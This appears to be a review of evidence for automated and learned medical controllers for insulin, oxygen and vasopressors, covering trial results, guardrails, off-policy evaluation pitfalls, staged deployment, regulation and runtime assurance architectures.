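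A hand-designed system can also include a learned component. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) added a neural network that detects meals and doses insulin for them, then compared this system with a hybrid controller in a randomised crossover trial. The network detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, but 16.6% of its detections were false, or about one every two days for someone who eats three meals a day. A full mealtime dose without a meal could cause severe low glucose, so such a system needs a tight limit on the dose it gives for a detected meal.

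### Advice on insulin doses

Four of the seven trials that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed tested software that recommends a dose and leaves the injection or the final decision to a person.

| System | Source of the dose | Share accepted or taken | Main result, system against comparator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNCDSS, for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes | Machine learning | 98.9% of recommendations, by physicians | 76.4% of time in range against 73.6% with senior endocrinologists |
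| PEPPER, for type 1 diabetes | Similar past meals | 87% of recommendations, by patients | 62.5% of time in range against 58.4% with a standard calculator |
| ABC4D, for type 1 diabetes | Similar past meals | 78.7% of recommendations, by patients | Time in range rose by 0.1 points against 1.9 with a standard calculator |
| Voice assistant, for type 2 diabetes | Fixed rules approved by clinicians | 82.9% adherence to insulin | 81.3% of patients reached their glucose goal against 25.0% with standard care |

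iNCDSS is the closest of the four to a learned controller in a hospital. The trial lasted five days, and the difference of 2.7 points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This met the trial's definition of "no worse than the endocrinologists". Severe low glucose and other serious events were no more frequent with the software.

The guardrail was physician approval, and physicians accepted all but about one in ninety of iNCDSS's recommendations. This could reflect good recommendations or inattentive checking, and the result does not show that iNCDSS would be safe without the physicians. All the patients were on specialist diabetes wards, where staff are better able than most to notice a bad insulin dose.

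Patients accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommended doses, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and they made larger cuts to the doses they changed. The final analysis covered 33 people over two 12-week periods and found no significant difference in glucose control. By cutting the doses, patients may have prevented some overdoses, but they may also have lost the benefit of having doses tailored to them. The trial could not separate these effects.

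PEPPER is especially useful because its researchers counted how often a safety limit took effect. For the typical participant, limits constrained 5% of recommended doses, or about one every five days at four doses a day. This doesn't show whether those doses would have caused harm, which the team could have estimated by simulating each patient's glucose with the uncapped dose. PEPPER also had low-glucose alarms and could suspend insulin for pump users. The difference in time in range was not significant, and the trial ended early because the device was discontinued.

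The voice assistant had the largest effect, although its dosing rules were not learned. Patients told it their morning glucose, and it applied a standard protocol for adjusting long-acting insulin, including dose reductions after low readings. It adjusted doses an average of 7.3 times in eight weeks, compared with 1.6 times under standard care, and most of the benefit probably came from these more frequent adjustments. A learned controller could outperform standard care in the same way without having learned anything useful, so a fairer comparison would be with simple rules applied equally often.

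Rodrigues and colleagues searched for trials up to July 2026. The systems they describe are based on neural networks, other machine learning and past cases, but none are based on reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the sepsis research. Their review therefore includes no randomised trials that support reinforcement learning, even for insulin, where frequent glucose readings make it easier to judge a dose.

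### The August 2026 oxygen trial

The largest of these trials with detailed results concerns oxygen. SAVE-O2 AI enrolled adults at four American hospitals who were receiving 1 to 10 litres of oxygen per minute. A device called the O2matic PRO100 adjusted the flow for one group for up to 72 hours. Nurses and respiratory therapists did it for the other. The aim in both groups was an oxygen saturation, measured with a clip on the finger, of 90% to 96%. Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) gives these results:

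| | Automatic (152 patients) | Manual (148 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time at 90–96% saturation | 85% | 63% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Respiratory failure within 28 days | 14 (9%) | 11 (7%) |
| Deaths in hospital within 28 days | 4 (2.6%) | 5 (3.4%) |

The improvement of 21 percentage points in time on target had a confidence interval of 18 to 25, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from avoiding excess oxygen. Over a day, the automatic group would spend about 2.2 hours above 96%, compared with 7 hours in the manual group. Time below 88% fell from about 52 minutes a day to 29.

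The trial did not show that patients fared better as a result. Both groups came off oxygen at about the same time. Respiratory failure was slightly more common in the automatic group, but the estimate was compatible with anything from a 37% lower rate to a rate about three times as high. Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* gives median hospital stays of 5.2 days with the device and 5.8 days without it, but no confidence interval for the difference.

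HealthDay (2026) described the treatment as "AI-driven oxygen delivery", and CU Anschutz (2026), the university that led the trial, also called it an AI system. The published description of the algorithm is much simpler. According to Hansen, Hove and colleagues (2018), in *Automated oxygen control with O2matic® during admission with exacerbation of COPD*, the device averages the saturation over the last 15 seconds and changes the flow every second in proportion to the distance from the target:

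change in flow = k · (target saturation − average saturation).

An engineer can choose the constant k, and nothing in the description involves learning from data. Because the device keeps adding these changes, it behaves much like the integral term of a PID controller. Hansen and colleagues tested an earlier version, so the manufacturer may have changed the algorithm since. Critical Care Reviews calls the PRO100 "trend-based", which also fits a hand-designed rule. On this evidence, SAVE-O2 AI is best read as a trial of a hand-designed controller, and its results should not count as support for learned ones.

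### How the oxygen guardrails performed

The SAVE-O2 AI researchers used several guardrails. The device could deliver at most 15 litres of oxygen per minute, and they recommended a maximum of 8 through an ordinary nasal tube. Automatic control ended if a patient needed more than 15 litres per minute or a ventilator. Patients also wore a second finger sensor, usually on the other hand, connected to the hospital's central monitoring. This was essential because the device sounded its alarms only in the patient's room.

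One incident exposed a weakness in these guardrails. A poor sensor signal led the PRO100 to raise a sleeping patient's oxygen flow to 15 litres per minute, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The range limit worked as designed but was too high to prevent the increase. The earlier O2matic kept the flow constant when it lost the signal altogether, but in this case the PRO100 still accepted the bad reading. When a reading is falsely low, the formula raises the flow every second until it reaches the maximum. After the incident, the researchers required humidified oxygen above 8 litres per minute, which makes a high flow less irritating but does not prevent a false reading from causing one. Limiting how fast the flow could rise while the two sensors disagreed would have addressed the cause.

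The second sensor also changed the estimate of how well the device worked. Automatic control increased time on target by 28 points when measured by the device's own sensor and by 14 when measured by the hospital's. The overall figure of 21 combines the two. Even 14 points is a large improvement, but a controller keeps its own reading on target, including any error in that reading, so trials that use only its sensor may exaggerate the benefit. A learned blood pressure controller could similarly be judged with an independent arterial line or cuff.

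Hansen and colleagues had earlier tested the O2matic on patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which too much oxygen can also be harmful. Nineteen patients completed four hours of automatic control and four of manual control, in random order. Their oxygen saturation was in range 85.1% of the time under automatic control and 46.6% under manual control. For most patients, the maximum flow was 6 litres per minute. In one case, staff ignored alarms about missing power and a low battery, and the oxygen stopped after two hours. The patient needed little oxygen and came to no harm. Afterwards, the manufacturer changed the alarm so that it flashes on the screen and warns of a shutdown.

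The calculation in the COPD trial left out time without a sensor signal, which was 2.9% of the automatic period. Counting all of that time as out of range would lower the result only slightly, from 85.1% to 82.6%. But if a learned controller stops often, leaving out the time after each stop could remove its most dangerous hours from the result.

Other trials of automatic oxygen control give similar results. In *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients*, a randomised crossover trial with four hours of each treatment, patients spent 96.5% of the time in the best range with automatic control and 89% with manual control. The number of low-oxygen episodes did not differ significantly. *Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen* found that automatic control reduced both alarms and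 manual adjustments in children. The drop in alarms suggests that an automatic loop need not add to alert fatigue.

*The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants* combined seven trials and found far fewer manual adjustments per hour under automatic control, though the size of the reduction varied widely. Average oxygen saturation was about the same under automatic and manual control, but an average can miss the swings that automatic control is meant to prevent. In *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial*, König, Stauch and colleagues (2024) set out how a multicentre trial in extremely premature babies would examine outcomes and safety instead of time in the target range alone.

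Ventilator trials have mostly been small. The largest human study in von Platen and colleagues' table of oxygen controllers had 15 patients. In a test on 243 patients, a hand-designed controller that sets breath size and rate chose settings that suited each patient's lungs. Many newer ventilator systems also apply hard limits to breath volume and pressure. Research on lung injury gives good reason for those limits, but a study of the controller's settings cannot show how many injuries the limits prevented.

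### What tight limits cost

Early hybrid insulin systems show how a guardrail can drive users away. These systems adjust the background flow of insulin and leave mealtime doses to the user. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first to go on sale in the United States, limited how long the pump could stay at its highest or lowest automatic rate, because a long spell at either extreme can mean a faulty sensor or a blocked tube. At the time limit, the pump prompted the user for a fingerstick glucose reading, and it left automatic mode if the user did not provide one. Prolonged high glucose could also end automatic control.

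Each rule made sense on its own, but together they caused frequent alarms, including at night, and many users spent long periods outside automatic mode. Some stopped using automatic mode altogether, citing the alarms, the exits and the repeated sensor calibrations. The pump often stopped automatic control when glucose was high, which is when the user most needed help. Medtronic's later 780G allows longer periods at the extremes, gives automatic correction doses and works with a sensor that needs no routine fingerstick calibration. The automatic doses make a false high reading more dangerous, though the better sensor partly offsets this risk.

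Researchers can underestimate how much benefit is lost to exits from automatic mode if they report results only for the time in that mode. Suppose automatic control adds 12 percentage points of time in range while it is running. The user gains about 11 points overall if it runs 90% of the time, but only 6 if it runs half the time. The true loss may be greater, because exits tend to happen during difficult hours. Trials should therefore count the whole day for everyone who started on the system, including people who stopped using it.

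A controller made less aggressive for safety can still improve both high and low glucose. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested a hand-designed dosing algorithm that the researchers had deliberately weakened to make it safer. At home and without remote monitoring, 36 adults used this system for 12 days and a pump and glucose sensor without automatic control for another 12. Time in range was 69% with the closed-loop system and 61% with the comparison system, while time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% and 3.5%, respectively. The closed-loop system ran 90.2% of the time, so it was off for about 28 hours of the 12 days. The trial did not include the stronger algorithm, so it cannot show how much benefit was lost by weakening it.

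Guardrails on who may use a controller also limit what a trial can show. The SAVE-O2 AI team screened 2,663 patients and enrolled 303, about one in nine. They excluded 1,455 expected to stop oxygen soon, 252 expected to need stronger breathing support and 65 whose clinical teams could not accept the assigned treatment. The first two exclusions are reasonable for a first large trial, but they mean it provides no evidence about patients who are getting worse quickly, for whom constant adjustment might help most and a mistake would do the most harm.

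### Isolating the effect of one guardrail

All of these trials tested the controller together with its limits and alarms, so good patient outcomes could be due to any of these, or to staff knowing that researchers were watching. To measure the effect of a guardrail, researchers would have to change it and keep everything else the same.

An insulin trial described by Rodrigues and colleagues could not measure the effect of its safety layer because both groups had it. The layer was a neural network that predicts low glucose and suspends insulin. The trial compared two controllers that respond to exercise, one fully automatic and one that asked the user to confirm the exercise. Time below 70 mg/dL during the 12-hour clinic session was 1.3% with the automatic controller and 2.5% with the one that asked for confirmation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unusually, the guardrail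 was learned, while engineers designed most of the dosing rules.

The O2matic has a "walking mode" that makes larger changes in oxygen flow than its resting mode. *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance* compared the walking mode with a fixed dose of oxygen. This trial, too, lacked a useful comparison, because testing the walking mode against the resting mode would have shown what patients lose during exercise when the adjustments are smaller.

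Trials can compare two guardrail settings in patients when both are reasonably safe. For example, a team could give each patient two days with a norepinephrine step limit of 0.05 per 15 minutes and two days with a limit of 0.08, in random order. The main measures would be time with low blood pressure, time with high blood pressure and the number of staff overrides. Removing the limit to count injuries would be unethical, so evidence that having a limit helps will have to come mostly from simulation and from records of the doses that limits blocked.

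Overrides are especially important to record because they show how much of the work clinicians did. The SAVE-O2 AI team planned to report how closely staff followed the assigned treatment, but according to Critical Care Reviews, the results omit the number of overrides and the length of interruptions. Without these figures, a hospital cannot tell how much supervision the device would need.

### Rare harm and the rule of three

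SAVE-O2 AI reported no serious adverse events, but a trial can miss a rare harm by chance. If a serious event affects a share p of patients, the probability of seeing none among n patients is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability equals 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No events in 300 patients is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1%. Only 152 of the patients in SAVE-O2 AI had the device controlling their oxygen, so the relevant limit is about 2%.

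The rule becomes inaccurate for very small groups, so the table uses the exact calculation.

| People treated without a serious event | Example | Highest compatible rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | The AIDANET trial's size | 39% |
| 15 | The first Virginia trial's size | 18% |
| 152 | Automatic group in SAVE-O2 AI | 2.0% |
| 300 | | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | | 0.01% |

Time on the device matters as well as the number of patients. Patients in SAVE-O2 AI used automatic control for a median of 42 hours, or roughly 270 patient-days in total. By the same rule, having no serious events in that time is compatible with a rate as high as one every 90 patient-days. A hospital with 20 patients on the device at all times could then see one every four or five days. The true rate is probably much lower, but the trial is too short to establish that.

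The rule also assumes that future patients and conditions resemble those in the trial. A fault that appears only after a software update, or only in patients who are bleeding, may have had no chance to occur during the trial. Retraining a learned controller restarts the count of patients treated without a serious event.

Comparing two groups takes far more patients. Researchers would need about 4,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 0.5% to 1%. Counting warning signs can help because they are more common than injuries. A trial might record every dose that a limit blocked, every false reading that changed treatment and every alarm that nobody answered in time. The incident with the oxygen flow at 15 litres per minute caused only a nosebleed, but it exposed a fault that could be much more serious with a vasopressor.

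## What evidence should come before a controller may act alone

Most learned controllers have never been through a trial in patients, and the evidence for them is usually a high score on past records. Researchers disagree about how much such a score should count when a hospital decides whether a controller may give advice or change doses itself.

Supporters of moving faster can point to the harm of waiting. Sepsis accounts for more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*). Past records cover far more patients than most trials could enrol, and doctors already make some decisions, such as when to add a second vasopressor, with little trial evidence.

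Opponents reply that a score from past records estimates what would have happened under doses the patients never received, and that this estimate can be badly wrong. Even enthusiasts seldom propose going straight from records to automatic control. Komorowski and colleagues called prospective testing of the AI Clinician necessary before clinical use. The main disagreement is over how much weight to give a good retrospective score, which depends on how researchers calculate it.

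### Importance weighting

A common method of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which counts past patients more heavily if their treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ,

where N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the total reward for patient n and wₙ is that patient's weight. The weight is a product over all the patient's treatment decisions:

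wₙ = Πₜ [ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ].

πₑ is the probability that the new policy would give the dose the patient received, and π_b is the probability that clinicians give that dose to patients in the same state.

Suppose clinicians give a certain dose to 40% of patients in some state, and the new policy would give it to 60%. The ratio is 1.5, which matters little for a single decision. But if the ratio is 1.5 at each of 20 decisions, the patient's weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. In a group of 1,000 where everyone else has a weight of 1, this patient makes up 77% of the total weight.

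Many researchers, including the AI Clinician's developers, divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of possible rewards. One heavily weighted patient can still decide the result. If the other 999 patients average 50 on a scale from −100 to +100, the policy scores 88 if that patient lived and −65 if that patient died.

### Effective sample size

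The effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting. A standard formula is

n_eff = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ².

In the example it comes to 1.7, so the 1,000 records are worth about as much as two patients.

The problem is worse for a policy that always chooses the same dose in a given state. Its ratio is zero whenever the clinician gave a different dose, and a single zero removes the patient from the calculation. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated such a policy for sepsis on 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero.

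The loss is this large because a patient is kept only if the clinicians agreed with the policy at every decision. If they agreed 70% of the time at each of 13 decisions, they would agree on all 13 for about 1% of patients, or 37 of the 3,855. Even evaluating a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice left only 167 patients. With so few patients, estimates of the death rate are imprecise. If 5 of 25 remaining patients died, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 41%.

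The 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay offers fewer chances for disagreement. The estimate is therefore least informative about long, complicated illnesses, where a better policy might help most.

Importance weighting is least informative for fast control loops, where automation would help most. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. Even if clinicians had an independent 95% chance of agreeing with each decision, they would match the controller for a whole day in only 0.7% of patients.

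### Why a guardrail changes the evaluation

Adding a guardrail creates a new policy, so πₑ has to describe the doses patients would receive after the guardrail has acted. In the earlier norepinephrine example, a step limit cut a request for 0.40 to 0.15. Evaluating the policy without the limit gives weight to past patients whose dose jumped to 0.40, while evaluating it with the limit gives weight to those whose dose rose to 0.15. The two evaluations may share no patients, so a good score for one version of the policy is no evidence for the other.

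The records must also be frequent enough to show the limit's effect. A limit of 0.05 per 15 minutes allows a rise of 0.80 over four hours, so data recorded every four hours would barely show it.

A confidence gate can make evaluation easier. When the gate defers, clinicians decide, and the ratio for that decision is 1 if they decide as they did in the past. If a gate deferred 15 of the 20 decisions in the earlier example, the patient's weight would fall from 3,325 to 7.6. But clinicians may behave differently once they know the software has deferred, as in the respiratory failure experiment described earlier.

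Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that when a controller only gives advice, clinicians accept, modify, delay or ignore its recommendations, which creates a joint human–AI policy. Records from before the software was introduced contain no decisions by doctors who had seen its advice, so reweighting those records cannot show how the joint policy would perform.

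### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most of the 500 models in the AI Clinician's own published evaluation, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that importance weighting made this possible. When very sick patients died despite good care, their deaths lowered the clinicians' score, but those cases got almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have treated the patients differently.

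Komorowski and colleagues replied that the never-treat score comes only from the healthiest patients, those who received neither drug. They said the same bias did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because a policy that exploited it would mostly recommend no treatment, but the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

The reply explains the odd result but also concedes that the method can rank an absurd policy above doctors. A milder form of the same selection could still favour a policy that does treat patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that one estimator ranked the never-treat policy first, while another ranked the learned policy first. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, were co-authors of that paper, so the two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests.

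Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. Their version withheld treatment for hours from a patient with low blood pressure. But it used hourly data, a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself. Their criticism of the AI Clinician's time step is stronger. If a vasopressor reverses a brief collapse in pressure within one four-hour step, the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

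In their defence, the developers reported 2.5 million simulated patient courses under the clinicians' policy, for which the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This suggests that the model represents existing care well. It does not test the model's predictions for doses that clinicians seldom gave, which are what matter for a new policy.

Another argument for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses came close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses for a similar learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses appears to do well.

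Learned policies can also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose would then depend largely on the random starting point.

Later work has not settled these doubts. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data and found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the reward. In some cases, random policies beat the learned ones. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds that common scores give a policy credit for imitating past clinicians, even when it copies their withdrawal of treatment from dying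 patients.

### The 2019 guidelines

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) turns these problems into three questions for readers of such studies. Did the algorithm have all the information that influenced the clinicians' decisions? How many patients did the evaluation effectively use? Will the policy behave as intended on new patients, given possible errors in the reward or data and later changes in treatment standards?

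The second question is the easiest to answer, because answering it takes only one extra number in the paper. The first has no statistical answer, because no test can prove that the records include every relevant factor. Clinicians have to judge this from their knowledge of the disease.

The guidelines conclude that learning from past records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. When a policy is close to current care, more patients remain in the evaluation, so its score is more reliable. This suggests a sensible compromise in which a strong retrospective result can justify testing a small change, such as starting a familiar drug an hour earlier, but provides less support for larger changes.

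### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

The OVISS study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, followed that advice in part. It examined only when doctors should add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the learned rule either recommended starting the drug or did not. The reward combined hospital survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

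The team derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

| In the 227 outside hospitals | Clinicians | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

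Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that corresponds to a death rate of about 35%. The rule also scored 31 points higher than clinicians when evaluated by importance weighting (interval 15 to 52). Those points are on the study's composite reward scale and do not translate directly into lives saved.

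This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had. The external test was large, the result held across the outside databases, and the rule concerns one familiar drug. But the recommended change is still big. For at least 56% of patients, the rule would start a drug that their doctors never gave.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment remain the main concern. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess. A team that drains an abscess quickly may also start vasopressin early, and the benefit of the drainage would then appear to come from the drug.

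A measure called the E-value shows how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √( RR · (RR − 1) ).

A fall in deaths from 40% to 35% gives a ratio of 1.14 and an E-value of about 1.5. A hidden factor associated with both the treatment and survival by risk ratios of about 1.5 could therefore explain the whole result. This calculation is rough because the study's analysis adjusts hour by hour, but a factor of that size is quite plausible in intensive care.

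The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test the OVISS rule, so they do not refute it. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

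According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings and then expand nationally. A randomised trial should come between those two steps and include a group treated by a simple rule, such as adding vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches 0.20. If the benefit comes from starting vasopressin earlier, a simple rule might do as well as the learned model.

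### A staged release of authority

Zhao orders the evidence for a learned policy into six levels: formulating the problem, checking what can be learned from the data, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study and monitoring after launch. Most published work on clinical treatment is at the lower levels. The paper is a narrative review, and nobody has yet shown that following its proposed framework prevents harm. Its main principle is still sound. The more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence should be required.

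For a controller that adjusts norepinephrine, the release could have five stages.

| Stage | What the controller does | What the team can learn | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Doses simulated patients | Whether it requests absurd doses, and how often the limits act | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Silent running | Calculates doses from live data that staff never see | How it copes with missing and false readings | What its own doses would do |
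| Advice | Shows a dose for a clinician to accept or change | How staff respond and which errors they catch | How it performs without them |
| Limited automatic use | Changes the dose by at most 0.05 around a clinician's order, in stable patients | The effect of its own doses, and whether alarms and fallbacks work | Rare harm and unstable patients |
| Monitored use | Works within the full approved range | Rare harm and gradual changes in performance | How the same patients would have done without it |

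Silent running takes few resources and exposes nobody to risk, but the patient's next reading results from the clinician's dose, not the controller's. Suppose a faulty controller requests an increase from 0.10 to 0.15 every 15 minutes while the clinician keeps the dose at 0.10. The log would contain the same small request repeatedly. Under automatic control, the same fault could take the dose to 0.50 in two hours. Zhao notes that a policy changes which conditions patients reach, so a model that was accurate under the clinicians' treatment may fail under the policy's. Teams should therefore feed the requests from silent running into a simulator to see where they would have led.

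Before each stage begins, the team should decide which results would allow the controller to advance and which would send it back. By the rule of three, ruling out a serious event rate above one per 1,000 patient-days takes 3,000 patient-days without an event. A unit with 20 patients on the controller would need 150 days. If the limit then widens from 0.05 to 0.10, the controller can give doses not tested in the earlier stage, and the count for those doses starts from zero.

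Staging does not replace a randomised comparison. Patients might do better during limited automatic use simply because staff are watching more closely. The advice stage and the limited automatic stage are good points for a trial, because existing safeguards are still in place and the hospital has not yet committed to the controller.

This approach partly addresses the concern that the usual process is too slow, because a controller that only suspends insulin for 30 minutes could pass through the stages quickly. A controller that adjusts a vasopressor should take much longer.

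### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

A pilot in Utah uses a much simpler form of staged release. Software renews patients' prescriptions, and physicians oversaw the first 250 renewals. Renewing a prescription is a far slower decision than adjusting an infusion, and the patient has usually taken the drug before, which is a reasonable argument for requiring less evidence.

Even if physicians found no serious errors in the pilot's 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. If the 250 renewals cover many drugs, there is even less evidence for each drug.

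A physician who reviews a renewal can also see only the errors visible at that moment, such as a drug that conflicts with another on the list. Harm that develops over the next three months would not appear in the count. A better design would check a random sample of renewals indefinitely and follow up the patients. Sampling 2% of 10,000 renewals would require only 200 reviews, and the sampling would continue to work after a software update or a change in the patients using the service.

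### Rules on decision support and oversight

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts it if it meets several conditions, and FDA's guidance on decision support explains how the agency applies them. The most important is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals from monitoring equipment is not exempt. A controller that changes a pump's rate by itself cannot qualify because it is not giving advice.

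A learned dosing policy would have trouble meeting the review condition, since an output like "The estimated value of this dose is 84.5" gives a doctor nothing to check. Developers may still be tempted to design for the exemption, because an exempt product can reach the advice stage without FDA review of its evidence. The experiments on clinician approval are a reason for caution, because doctors who can review a recommendation often barely look at its explanation.

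The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act classes most medical AI as high-risk. According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), manufacturers must meet the Act's requirements in addition to the existing rules for medical devices. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

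A ventilator controller that works within limits set by a doctor and has a clear stop button could comply with the Act, which does not require human approval of every decision. It is harder to show that a nurse with several patients can intervene in time, and a manufacturer could do so only by testing the system with real staff.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must still follow the device rules.

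### Locked models and planned changes

Most approved medical AI is locked, meaning the model does not change while in use. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* attributes this to the approval process, which regulators designed for fixed products. A trial also tests only one version. If a controller learned from every patient, the version treating the hundredth patient would differ from the one that treated the first, and nobody could say which version the evidence applied to.

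Locking a model leaves it exposed to distribution shift. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), an analysis of updates to FDA-approved AI devices, notes that never updating a model can also endanger patients. For example, a controller trained before a hospital adopted a new vasopressor would continue to dose as if the drug did not exist.

FDA handles updates through the predetermined change control plan described earlier. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) gives examples of changes that a plan can cover: new inputs (such as compatibility with another device), a retrained or redesigned model, and slight changes to the intended use. The updated product must remain safe and effective, as judged by measures set in advance.

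For a norepinephrine controller, a cautious plan might allow retraining on new records from the same kind of unit. The plan should exclude a higher dose ceiling, a second drug or a move from advice to automatic use, because each gives the controller more authority than the evidence for the old version covers.

Hospitals also need a way to check each update before it reaches patients. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a governance framework for clinical AI that would keep a register of versions, log changes, and let hospitals return to an earlier version. Every update would go through regression testing, which checks that what worked before still works, and then run in shadow mode (silent running) before gaining more autonomy.

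To regression-test an update to a dosing controller, the team could run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 stored decisions and list every case where the doses differ by more than 0.05. If there are 2,000 such cases, clinicians could examine a random 100, plus the 50 with the largest differences. An update that passes would still have to repeat silent running, because stored data cannot show how it handles a new monitor.

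A controller that clinicians nearly always follow makes later versions harder to evaluate. In the hospital insulin trial described earlier, physicians accepted 98.9% of the software's recommendations, and records from such a ward contain few other doses. If a new version prefers a dose that clinicians now give only 1.1% of the time, the importance ratio is about 91 for one such decision and more than 8,000 for two. The old version's choices would also dominate any data used for retraining.

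Hospitals could deliberately preserve some variation in dosing. When two doses seem equally good and both are well within the limits, such as 0.15 and 0.16, the software could choose between them at random and record the probability. Zhao recommends a similar design, the micro-randomised trial, for phone-based health programmes, where a poor choice does little harm. For vasopressors, the differences between doses would have to be very small and an ethics committee would need to agree, but the records would then contain a fair comparison that ordinary care never provides.

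## How aircraft, cars and robots constrain learned controllers

Aviation engineers also work with controllers that nobody can fully verify. For commercial aircraft, a failure that violates a strict safety constraint must be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers can instead leave the complicated controller unverified and build a simpler, verified system around it.

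### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a controller's output during operation and replaces it when it would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common form, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, is normally in control. If the monitor predicts danger, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller.

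*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in S, and u_b otherwise.

Here x is the vehicle's current state, u_des is the action the primary controller requests, u_b is the backup action and u_act is the action the vehicle carries out. φ(x, u_des) is the predicted state one time step later, and S is the set of safe states.

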